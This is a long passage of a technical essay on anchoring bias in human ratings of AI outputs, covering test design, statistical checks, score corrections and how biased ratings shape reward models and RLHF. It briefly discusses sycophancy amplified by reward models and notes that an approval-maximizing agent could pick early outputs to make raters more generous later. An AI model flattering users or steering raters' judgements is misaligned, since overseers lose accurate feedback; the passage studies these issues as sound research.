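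*Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) reports an average index of 0.61 for players of a forecasting game, compared with 0.49 in the 1995 experiment. But the anchors in the game were true and relevant facts, such as the longest recent flight time on a route, so players had good reason to use them. The index measures how far an anchor moves people's answers, whether or not the move is justified. In the three-group test, the suggestions carry no information because every output gets both a high and a low suggestion.

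Players also chose whether to open the hint that contained the anchor. Only those who opened it were randomly assigned a high or low version, so they may have differed from the control group. A rating team would have the same problem if it compared raters who clicked to see a reference with those who didn't.

With only one anchor, the index is the anchored group's shift from the unanchored median, divided by the distance from that median to the anchor. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* uses this version but replaces the unanchored median with an official disease rate, because people struggled to guess the rate without a hint. This substitution can make the index show anchoring where there is none. Suppose raters give an output 66 with or without a reference scored 100, and an expert gives it 60. With the expert's score as the baseline, the index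 is 6/40, or 0.15, although the reference had no effect.

#### How many raters

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 20 and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups at the 5% significance level. The number of independent ratings needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 251

Ratings from the same person aren't independent, because a lenient rater tends to be lenient throughout. If each rater gives m ratings that correlate with one another at ρ, the team needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many ratings as it would if they were independent. Statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. For 50 ratings per rater and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8.

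| Ratings per rater | Design effect | Raters per group | Ratings per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 251 | 251 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 70 | about 700 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 54 | about 2,700 |
| 200 | 40.8 | 51 | about 10,200 |

Longer sessions barely reduce the number of people needed. Researchers can reduce it more by having everyone first rate the same ten outputs without suggestions, then subtracting each rater's average on those ten from their average on the next 50. This removes each rater's constant leniency, so about 24 raters per group are enough. The first ten outputs may affect raters' standards, but equally in every group.

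The same formula applies to groups of raters who resemble one another, for instance because they work for the same vendor. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 raters in clusters of 200. If judgements within a cluster correlate at 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who rate model outputs for training.

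The main comparison should be between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups. If the unanchored score lies halfway between the anchors, each anchor shifts ratings by only half the difference between the two groups, so comparing either group with a no-anchor group takes four times as many raters. Palo Alto University's summary of a meta-analysis of legal decisions reports an average effect of d = 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without, which implies a smaller ratio, about two and a half times as many people. The no-anchor group is still useful for showing whether one anchor shifts ratings much more than the other.

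A simple analysis is to average each rater's ratings and compare these averages between groups. Treating all 2,700 ratings as independent would make the confidence interval about 3.3 times too narrow. A team that uses the bootstrap should resample whole raters, with replacement, to avoid errors like those in the dispute over translation references.

Finding no difference between groups doesn't rule out anchoring. With 54 raters per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero is still compatible with a w of 0.08. The slider experiments suggest an effect of that size, and detecting it would take about 120 raters per group.

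### Checks on ratings already collected

Ratings from a finished project can contain signs of anchoring, but without random assignment each sign has other possible causes. The five checks below go from the simplest to the most demanding. If a team runs them all at the 5% level and they are independent, there is a 23% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong.

#### Position plots

The team plots the average score at each position in the session. A slope means ratings drift, most likely because of fatigue, learning or a changing standard. Anchoring on the opening items could also cause a slope that levels off after about ten items.

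The slope may not come from anchoring if better outputs happened to come later, or if strict raters quit early and left only lenient ones at the end. Subtracting each output's average rating across positions corrects for differences in output quality, but only if different raters saw that output at different positions. Plotting ratings only from raters who finished the session corrects for strict raters quitting early.

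A flat line doesn't rule out fatigue, because a tired rater may keep the same average while distinguishing less between good and bad outputs. A second plot showing how closely scores track other raters' scores at each position would reveal this.

#### Regression on the previous score

The regression that Mathur and colleagues ran on translation ratings needs only the order of the items and a measure of their quality. Its false positives come mainly from raters who are generous for several items in a row. Replacing the previous output's score with its quality avoids this, provided the quality measure comes from other raters who saw the items in different orders.

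The team can check whether the items were in random order by adding the quality of the next output to the regression. Raters haven't seen that output yet, so it can't influence their current rating. If it still predicts that rating, similar outputs were probably next to each other.

Short sessions can also produce false contrast. Subtracting a rater's average from a random sequence of n scores makes neighbouring scores correlate at about −1/n. This correlation is negligible for 100 items but is −0.1 for ten.

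#### Heaping at the slider's starting point

Many identical scores at the point where a slider's handle started suggest that some raters left it there. But if the handle started at 50, raters could also have chosen that score because it is a round number and the natural score for a middling output. The slider in the translation data started at the midpoint and had marks dividing it into quarters, so raters had two reasons to choose 50.

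Comparing the cluster of ratings at 50 with the clusters at 25 and 75 gives a rough idea of how much rounding contributes. A more convincing test is to change the scale's starting point for some raters and see whether the cluster moves with it.

#### Swapped pairs

For pairwise comparisons, the team looks at pairs that raters saw in both orders. There is a sign of an order effect if raters chose whichever response came first both times more or less often than they chose whichever came second both times. A high total of inconsistent choices is not itself a sign of one. If the same people judged both orders, half the pairs should have started in each order so that learning or fatigue doesn't favour one position.

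#### Similarity to the reference

Finally, the team can test whether outputs that share more words with the reference get higher scores. They usually will, even without anchoring, because good answers often resemble each other. If the team has a second reference that raters didn't see, it can include similarity to each reference in a regression. Quality should affect both similarities about equally, so if scores are more strongly linked to similarity with the reference raters saw, that suggests bias.

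The post-edit test that Ma and colleagues ran is another way to separate an output's quality from its resemblance to the reference. An expert should read the outliers before anyone blames the raters, since a mistake in the reference can cause an outlier, as it did in Ma and colleagues' data.

### Correcting the scores

#### Standardizing each rater's scores

To standardize scores, the team subtracts each rater's average and divides by the rater's standard deviation. This removes constant leniency and differences in how much of the scale people use. Under the linear model, it also removes the effect of an anchor that is the same for every item. With a reference worth 100, a rater's average becomes (1 − w) times its unanchored value plus 100w, and the standard deviation is multiplied by 1 − w. Standardizing cancels both changes, so the scores are the same as they would be without the reference.

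Standardizing each rater's scores doesn't remove the effect of an anchor that changes from item to item. Mathur and colleagues found an effect of the previous translation even after standardizing each worker's scores. Standardizing doesn't remove the effect of suggested scores either, because a high suggestion raises one output relative to the rater's others.

Standardizing can also remove real differences. If one rater sees only outputs from an excellent model and another sees only outputs from a poor one, both sets of ratings will average zero. Standardizing is therefore safest when every rater gets a similar mix of outputs. Even then, standardized scores only show how outputs compare with one another, not whether a model deserves 60 or 80.

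#### Models with terms for order and anchor

A regression can estimate several influences on a rating at once, such as the output's quality, the rater's leniency, the position in the session, the previous output and the anchor. For pairwise comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model with an order term can similarly estimate the effects of output quality and presentation order together.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, describe an elaborate version for scores on an ordered scale. It estimates separately for each rater how the quality of the previous item affects the next score. It also fits a smooth curve for how well raters distinguish good items from bad ones as the session goes on, to capture learning or fatigue. They contrast this with earlier models of drift in severity, so a team whose raters only become more generous may need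 one of those. They also warn that a panel of about five raters is too small to support conclusions about raters in general.

A regression can't estimate the effect of an anchor that never changes. If every rater sees a reference answer scored 100, the anchor's effect can't be distinguished from general leniency. Scores suggested by a capable model do vary, but they tend to be high for good outputs, so the regression may count a rater's independent agreement with an accurate suggestion as anchoring. Replacing the suggestion with a random number for a small share of the items would solve this, though those ratings would be less useful for other purposes.

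Once the team has an estimate of w, it can rearrange the linear model to recover the unanchored rating:

v = (r − wa) / (1 − w)

For the answer about bread, r = 74, a = 100 and w = 0.35, so the corrected rating is 39/0.65 = 60. This result depends heavily on w. It would be 65 with w = 0.25 and 53 with w = 0.45. If random variation enters after the anchor has acted, dividing by 0.65 also makes that variation about 1.5 times larger. The correction can't recover the rater's original opinion if the anchor has changed it.

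#### Why a constant doesn't work

Subtracting the average shift from every score is wrong even in the linear model, because the shift, w(a − v), depends on the score v that the output deserves. With a reference worth 100 and w = 0.35, an output that deserves 20 gains 28 points and one that deserves 90 gains 3.5. Subtracting the average of the two shifts, about 16 points, would leave the poor output 12 points too high and the good one 12 points too low.

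The pull also varies with the item being judged. *Perceptual anchoring effects* reports an experiment in which people estimated what percentage of an image showed a certain feature. The gap between high-anchor and low-anchor estimates was largest when the true figure was around 50% and smallest when it was extreme, whereas the linear model predicts the same gap for every image. If ratings behave similarly, mediocre outputs will shift more than excellent or terrible ones.

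An anchor's effect also depends on its direction and distance. In *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, people changed their initial estimates by an average of 24.5% after a higher anchor and 18.4% after a lower one. The shift grew with the anchor's distance, then levelled off between 60% and 80%. If the shift is the same at both distances, w is a quarter lower at 80% than at 60%.

Lee and Morewedge (2021) offer a reason why items differ. They measure anchoring relative to the range of answers a person finds plausible. Suppose a rater would accept any score from 55 to 65 for the answer about bread, but anything from 40 to 80 for a legal answer. If a high anchor makes the rater stop a quarter of the way down from the top of each range, the scores are 62.5 and 70. Both ranges are centred on 60, so the anchor adds 2.5 points to the bread answer's score and 10 to the legal answer's.

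Estimating a separate w for each rater is also impractical. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) collected data from 41 studies with 9,825 people. On average, a person's susceptibility on one question correlated with their susceptibility on another at only 0.13. By a standard formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 28 anchored questions per person. Even with that many questions, a generous rater could easily look like one who is anchored on 100.

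### Warnings, training and incentives

Preventing anchoring would avoid these statistical problems, but the simplest measure, warning raters, doesn't seem to work. Röseler reports that three replications of earlier experiments, with 657 people in total, found no evidence that warning people changes how strongly they anchor. *FORRT's The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* also lists a 2021 report that found evidence against an effect of warnings on anchors people come up with themselves. This isn't surprising, since a rater who hears that suggestions can bias people still doesn't know how far their own score has moved.

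Evidence conflicts on whether incentives reduce anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds weaker or no anchoring when people have incentives. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people in which incentives had little or no effect. *50 Years of Anchoring* presents both the meta-analysis and the experiment, and notes the disagreement. The experiment deserves more weight because studies that pay for accuracy may differ from other studies in many other ways. A bonus might still make careless raters read more closely.

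Making people answer for their judgements is no more promising, since it did not reduce anchoring in Brewer, Chapman and colleagues' *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (2007). Doctors' risk estimates were 23% after a low anchor and 53% after a high one, but their treatment choices were the same in both groups. A team could test whether anchors also shift ratings of model outputs without changing choices between them by adding a pairwise choice at the end of the three-group test.

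The evidence on training is less direct. Players in Yasseri and Reher's forecasting game learned how accurate each prediction had been, yet those who answered more than half of the questions were no less influenced by the anchors than occasional players. Players with a better record before the experiment had no significant advantage either. The anchors were useful facts, though, so players had little reason to learn from feedback to ignore them. Training raters on misleading suggestions, with feedback after each one, would be a fairer test.

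Considering the opposite means asking raters to think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong. A rater who sees a suggested score of 81 would first list ways the output falls short of it. If selective accessibility causes anchoring, this brings the neglected evidence to mind, and if people adjust too little, it gives them a reason to keep adjusting. Both the meta-analysis and the large experiment found that debiasing in general reduces anchoring, but they don't establish how much this exercise would help raters. The exercise also takes time on every item, and a rater who lists only faults after a high suggestion may score too harshly. A team could try it by adding another pair of high-anchor and low-anchor groups to its test.

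In the same experiment, putting a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference, so moving a scored reference to the previous screen is unlikely to be enough. A team that can do without the score should remove it.

### What a rating study should report

Public preference datasets usually contain the prompts, the responses and the raters' choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that timestamps are often available and rater IDs less reliably so, while breaks, workload and what raters saw earlier are usually missing. Without these details, outsiders can't run most of the checks above. A published study should state:

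- what raters saw besides the output, including the wording, label and score of any reference or suggestion
- the scale's end labels and numbers, where the slider started and how the software recorded an untouched one
- how the team assigned raters and ordered the items, with an anonymous rater ID, position, time and left or right placement for every rating
- the number of raters, the ratings per rater, how strongly one person's ratings correlate and how the confidence intervals allow for this
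- breaks, and any changes to the guidelines, the form or the workforce during the project
- the results of any anchoring test, including the smallest effect it could reliably detect
- the original scores alongside any corrected ones, with the rules for excluding raters and any departures from the planned analysis

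## Using anchored ratings to train models and to describe a rater's judgement

A team that can't keep anchors away from its raters may still want to train a model on the ratings. The harm from anchoring then depends mostly on whether it favours some kinds of output over others. If an anchor affects every output alike, it can be harmless even when it is strong. But even a weak anchor can change how the trained model writes if it raises the ratings of a particular style.

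### What a reward model learns

A reward model sees the prompt and the output, but not the reference on the rater's screen or the items the rater saw earlier. If raters gave the same output different scores, the reward model still has to predict a single number, f. The usual method for training on ratings looks for the f with the smallest average squared error. If an output's ratings R have mean m, this error is:

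average of (f − R)² = (f − m)² + variance of R

The variance doesn't depend on f, so the best prediction is m, the average rating. If half the raters gave the answer about bread 60 and half gave it 74, the reward model learns to predict 67.

Under the linear model of anchoring with a constant w, the average rating is:

f = (1 − w)v + w × (average anchor for this output)

If every output has the same anchor, the last term is a constant and the ranking stays the same. If each rater sees the items in a separate random order, the previous score varies from rating to rating but averages about the same for every output. It therefore adds a constant and a little noise.

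Suggested scores do more damage because they don't shift every rating by the same amount. With w = 0.4, the suggested score makes up 40% of what the reward model learns. If the model that made the suggestions overrates long answers by 10 points, the reward model will overrate them by 4, even if no rater prefers long answers.

Using different rating set-ups for different prompts matters less. Suppose raters see a reference for factual questions but not for creative ones, and factual answers get higher scores as a result. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so an increase they all share has no effect. The score gaps between factual answers also shrink, which weakens the pressure to improve them. Mixing set-ups is more harmful if raters saw one system's outputs with a reference and another's without, because the reward model can then learn to favour the first system's style.

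#### Ratings and comparisons

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' feedback but isn't in the reward model's input. Its examples include who the rater is and which criterion they applied. A reference answer or an earlier item also fits the definition.

They prove that a reward model trained on ratings learns the average over hidden contexts, as in the derivation above, but that one trained on pairwise comparisons learns to rank outputs by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another output.

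An invented example shows how ratings and comparisons can favor different answers. In 60% of sessions, the reference resembles answer X, and raters give X 62 and Y 60. In the other 40%, it resembles Y, and they give X 50 and Y 70. Y has the higher average rating, at 64 against 57.2, but raters asked to choose between the two would pick X 60% of the time. A reward model trained on the ratings would score Y higher, and one trained on the comparisons would score X higher, because comparisons don't record how much better an answer was.

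Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the two rankings agree if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every output. Randomizing the order roughly does this. In general, though, no amount of comparison data is enough to recover the ranking by average rating.

### The push towards the reference's style

Suppose raters give an output v points for its quality and up to c extra points for resembling the reference. If s is its likeness to the reference, from 0 to 1, the reward model learns to predict v + c × s. If c = 6, and two equally good answers have likenesses of 0.8 and 0.3, the first gets 3 more points than the second.

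The reward model is never given the reference, so it can apply to new prompts only the features that the references share, such as tone, length or layout. The references are likely to share a style if a single writer or language model produces them all. If their style varies, the reward model has less to learn.

Developers then use the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which also penalizes the trained model for differing too much from the original one. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β favours high-reward responses more strongly.

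Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this rule to work out how training changes the frequency of any feature of the responses. For a small β, the change is about β times the covariance between the feature and the reward. With likeness to the reference as the feature, this gives:

change in average likeness ≈ β × (covariance of s and v + c × variance of s)

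The covariance of s and v reflects that good answers may resemble the reference for good reasons. The other term comes from the anchor and is positive whenever c is positive and the original model's responses vary in how closely they resemble the reference. Training therefore pushes the model towards the reference's style even if that style is no better than any other.

Suppose the original model was equally likely to give either of the two answers that differ by 3 points. When the trained model gives one of them, it gives the one that resembles the reference 57% of the time if β = 0.1 per point, and 82% of the time if β = 0.5. Harder training (a larger β) therefore turns a small bias in the ratings into a large change in style.

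This push is a deduction, and its size depends on c, which may be small. The translation studies described earlier found little sign that raters reward wording that resembles the reference. No study discussed here compares models trained on ratings from people who saw different references.

#### The nearest tests

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistake. For each prompt in a set that contained mistakes, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several new responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more samples, the kept responses agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing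 responses had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

This is good evidence that a bias in the reward carries over into the trained model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that raters cause the bias, because the researchers used existing reward models and did not examine the ratings used to train them.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines surface features more directly, using pairs of responses that isolate one feature at a time. The preferences predicted by trained models differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the pairs. To correct this, the researchers added training pairs in which the response with the favoured feature is marked as worse. A team that suspects its reference answers are imposing a style could add similar pairs for that style.

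Researchers could test directly, without training a chatbot, whether anchoring carries over from ratings to a reward model. One group of raters could score outputs next to formal references, while another scores the same outputs next to conversational references of equal quality. The researchers would train a reward model on each set of ratings, then use both models to score formal and conversational versions of new answers. If anchoring has carried over, the first group's model will score the formal versions higher, relative to the conversational ones, than the second group's model does.

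### Three papers on unreliable feedback

Three papers from 2026 deal with what happens when raters' feedback doesn't reflect a stable opinion of the output. None measures how an anchor in a rating session shifts ratings, so they apply to anchoring only by analogy.

#### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express any preference. They cite one person in the PRISM dataset who rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

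Their main result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. According to the abstract, filtering out the less consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points, though both figures need qualifying.

The 13-point gap (13.19 exactly) is between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. Dropping either half moves the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

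To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly sampled five annotators and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with sampling from all annotators, sampling only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and sampling only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The researchers don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts. If the percentage covers all 28 changes, filtering out the inconsistent half changed the verdict for only about 11% of prompts. They also don't report how many verdicts would change if they dropped a random half, which they would need to show that consistency matters.

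Their measure of inconsistency is also questionable. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme and across random sets of prompts. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe cases within a theme therefore looks inconsistent. This could help explain why the "inconsistent" annotators gave lower harm ratings on average, since a person who calls everything about self-harm very harmful would look consistent.

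The repeated PRISM items avoid this problem, because the prompt, the response and the model were identical. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same item differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 of them involved content nobody could have a real preference about. But they did not look at what the person had seen before each rating. Someone who had just read a much warmer greeting might reasonably give the next one a lower score. The paper defines a measure of order consistency and says that low values suggest anchoring or careless answering, but doesn't report a test of it.

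#### The rater-state framework

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support, and that a chatbot trained on those raters' choices could learn this style. They collected no ratings and describe the paper as a hypothesis and a plan for an audit.

The same arithmetic applies to anchoring. If a fraction f of the labels comes from affected raters, and anchoring raises their probability of choosing a certain response by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits this exactly scores the response 0.12 higher than the other. Training with β = 10 then multiplies the odds of that response relative to the other by e^1.2, or about 3.3. Collecting more labels doesn't remove the shift, as with any anchor that raters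 share.

The proposed audit would test finished models for the effects of stressed raters. It uses 200 prompts, a quarter of them about trauma, and measures features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings. The planned pilot compares three training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B. GPT-4o, rather than people, rated the new preference comparisons used to train that model, so the pilot can check whether the measures work but not whether stressed raters affect models.

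Anchoring is easier to study. An evaluator can randomly assign raters to different references, whereas deliberately distressing them would raise serious ethical problems.

#### Weighting labels by rationality

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose giving less weight to choices that look biased. Standard methods use the Bradley–Terry model with an extra factor, β, so the log-odds of choosing response 1 over response 2 are:

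β × (reward 1 − reward 2)

In this formula, β is the rater's rationality, not the training pressure above. With β = 0, the rater chooses at random, and with a large β the rater almost always picks the response with the higher reward. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they lower β for the choices more likely to be biased instead of using one β for all the data.

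The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions that can lead people into known errors, including anchoring. They simulated the human ratings by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. On the larger of two datasets, a model trained with the adjusted weights chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Models trained with the same β for every label chose the correct answer about 1.7% of the time.

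The contrast is so large because biased labels were in the majority. When three labels favour one answer and one favours the other, equal weights always produce a reward model that prefers the majority's answer. The model prefers the correct answer only if its label gets more than three times the weight of a biased one. The method therefore depends on recognizing bias reliably. The trained model improved by over 80 percentage points relative to one with a fixed β on types of bias that the judging model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point on the four types detected with less than 55% accuracy.

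This is a problem for anchored ratings. In the anchoring questions, the anchor is part of the question, so the judging model is given it. In a rating session, the anchor may be a reference or an earlier item, and the choice it affects may be between two reasonable answers. A judge given only the prompt, the responses and the choice cannot detect that a different reference would have reversed the choice. Giving the judge the session log might help, though nobody has tested this in this setting.

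Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, because their method uses a language model to decide which human choices to give less weight. The risk is greater for questions of taste than for their test questions, which have correct answers.

### Does a rater have an approval function?

It is natural to describe a rater's judgement as a function that takes an output and returns a rating. The evidence on anchoring provides a simple argument against this:

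1. An approval function gives each output a single rating.
2. The same rater would give the same output different ratings after different histories, meaning everything the rater saw earlier in the session or sees alongside the output.
3. So no function of the output alone describes how the rater will respond.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so its strength depends on the evidence for the second one. Most experiments give each person only one history, but if two randomly assigned groups reliably give the same output different average ratings, at least some people would have given a different rating with the other history. The argument does not establish the size of the effect, however. For a good worker in the translation data, the previous score had an effect of less than one point on a 100-point scale, and an approval function would describe that worker well for most purposes.

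The issue matters for proposals that make a person's approval the target of an AI system. In Paul Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, an agent, Arthur, estimates the rating that a person, Hugh, would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Hugh's ratings depend on his history, this instruction is incomplete because it doesn't specify which alternatives he considers first or what he compares the action with. Thinking for longer may weaken some anchors, but it also adds to that history, because Hugh has to consider the arguments in some order.

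An anchor can change which action Arthur takes if it raises Hugh's ratings of some actions more than others, but not if it raises them all equally. Anchoring also creates a risk when a system tries to maximize its total rating over many outputs, because it could gain by choosing early outputs that make Hugh more generous later. An agent that chooses each action only for that action's own rating doesn't have this incentive.

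There are three natural ways to keep an approval function in spite of the argument.

#### Average over histories

An evaluator can define the approval of an output as its average rating over many random histories. This average depends only on the output, and it is roughly what a reward model learns from ratings in random order. Averaging also fits the idea that a person draws on different considerations each time.

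The average depends on which histories the evaluator includes. The speech tests showed that a system can lose more than a point on a five-point scale when raters hear it only alongside better systems. Two teams with different pools of outputs would therefore get different approval functions for the same people, without either being wrong.

An average can also hide which answer raters usually prefer. In the example with answers X and Y, Y has the higher average score, although raters prefer X in most sessions. As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each output. In a dataset where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, one version of their method attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context, compared with 11% and 23% for the two parts of the dataset separately. The method can show that something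 unrecorded affected the ratings, but not whether it was an anchor or a difference of opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth training on. They make exceptions for people who have no preference and for variation that follows features a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of presentation. Randomizing the order removes much of that second kind of variation from the average, but averaging can't produce a preference that the annotator doesn't have.

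#### Fix one history

Alternatively, the evaluator can define approval as the rating an output gets after the rater has had one standard history, such as a particular set of practice examples. Other teams can then repeat the measurement, as they can with a boiling point reported at a standard pressure. "Considered at length" is a loose version of this approach.

The result describes the rater only under that protocol, and someone has to justify choosing that protocol. If the protocol includes a reference answer, it also preserves any bias towards the reference's style. Rating one output changes the history for the next, so strictly fixing the history would mean rating one output per session, or 1,000 sessions for 1,000 outputs. A standard warm-up followed by random order needs fewer sessions, but it fixes the history for only the first output and averages over varying histories for the rest.

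In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), as Ghafouri and colleagues summarize it, Paul Slovic argues that people often have no complete set of preferences to reveal. They build one when asked, from whatever seems relevant, and may even choose A over B and then give B the higher score. Ratings made with a blank history, meaning no reference and no earlier items, therefore may not reveal what the rater really thinks, which weakens the case for treating them as the standard.

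On this view, the unanchored rating v in the linear model is one of many ratings a person could have given, depending on what they had seen before. A person who sees a single answer about bread still has to compare it with something, perhaps the last explanation they read elsewhere. The pull weight w is still useful for measuring how far ratings move from a chosen baseline, but it doesn't measure how far they move from the truth. The argument is strongest for questions of tone or politics. It is weaker for factual errors, because an answer's accuracy doesn't depend on the rater's judgement.

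#### Call the difference noise

The simplest reply is that the rater does have an approval function, and what the rater saw earlier adds random error to it. This works well for the effect of the preceding item when items are shown in random order, because the errors are small and average out.

Treating the errors as random means giving up on predicting them, and it fails when they depend on the output. An evaluator can check for this by randomly assigning histories. If an output's average rating differs between histories by more than chance would explain, the difference isn't random error, although it can still act like noise in the final average. If the difference also varies between kinds of output, as it would if formal references helped formal answers, collecting more ratings with the same references won't remove it.

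Averaging over rating histories is the best of these approaches for ranking systems or training a reward model, provided that the histories don't favour any kind of output. A fixed history is better for tracking scores over several years. To predict a person's next rating, an evaluator has to treat it as a function of both the output and the rater's state.

### What the rater state must contain

A description of the rater's state is complete if nothing else about the rater's history helps to predict the next rating. The aim is to find the shortest description that still predicts well. A list of everything the rater has seen would be complete but useless, because hardly any two raters have identical histories.

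If only the previous score matters, one number is enough. Earlier items then affect the current rating only through that score, and their effect fades quickly. When w is 0.03, as it is for good workers in the translation data, a 25-point difference two items back changes the current rating by about 0.02 points.

However, a state that contains only the previous score can't account for the experiments on opening items. Suppose two raters have both just scored an answer 95, one after seeing answers of mixed quality and the other after seeing nineteen excellent ones. Such a state predicts the same next rating for both. But in the search experiments described earlier, a single good document raised the next label and twenty good ones in a row lowered later labels, probably because a long run changes the rater's standard.

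A summary of the range can represent that standard. Let L and U be the quality of the worst and best outputs the rater has seen. If raters partly stretch their scores to fill the scale, a simple model is:

r = (1 − k)v + k × 100 × (v − L)/(U − L)

Here k is the degree of stretching. Suppose k = 0.2 and an output deserves 60. A rater who has seen outputs from 20 to 95 gives it about 59, and one who has seen only outputs from 50 to 90 gives it 53. If the previous score were added, the model could produce both assimilation to the last item and contrast with the whole set, using three numbers. The model is only a sketch, and other summaries of earlier items, such as their average and spread, might predict better.

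If the first ten or so items fix the rater's standard, the state should contain the range of those items and the rater's current position in the session. If the standard keeps changing, the state should contain the range of all items so far. An evaluator could test which is true by showing some raters a terrible output as the thirtieth item and checking whether their later scores rise.

When there is a reference answer, numbers are probably not enough to describe the rater's state. If selective accessibility is right, the state has to include either the qualities the reference brought to mind or the text of the reference. To account for fatigue, it would also have to include at least the time spent working. The stress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe may not show up in the session log.

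To test whether a summary is complete, an evaluator can create two histories that the summary treats as identical, for instance with the same worst, best and last outputs but different ones in between. If randomly assigned raters then give the same next output different average ratings, the summary omits something that affects ratings. Detecting a difference as small as 2 points takes almost 1,600 people per group if the standard deviation is 20 points and each person gives one rating.

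A team that records the rater state can also give it to the reward model as an input. The reward model could then learn how raters score an output with each reference, and the team could train its chatbot on the scores predicted without a reference or averaged across many references. The team has to assign references at random for this to work. If outputs in one style always appear with a reference that favours that style, the reward model can't separate the effect of the style from the effect of the reference.
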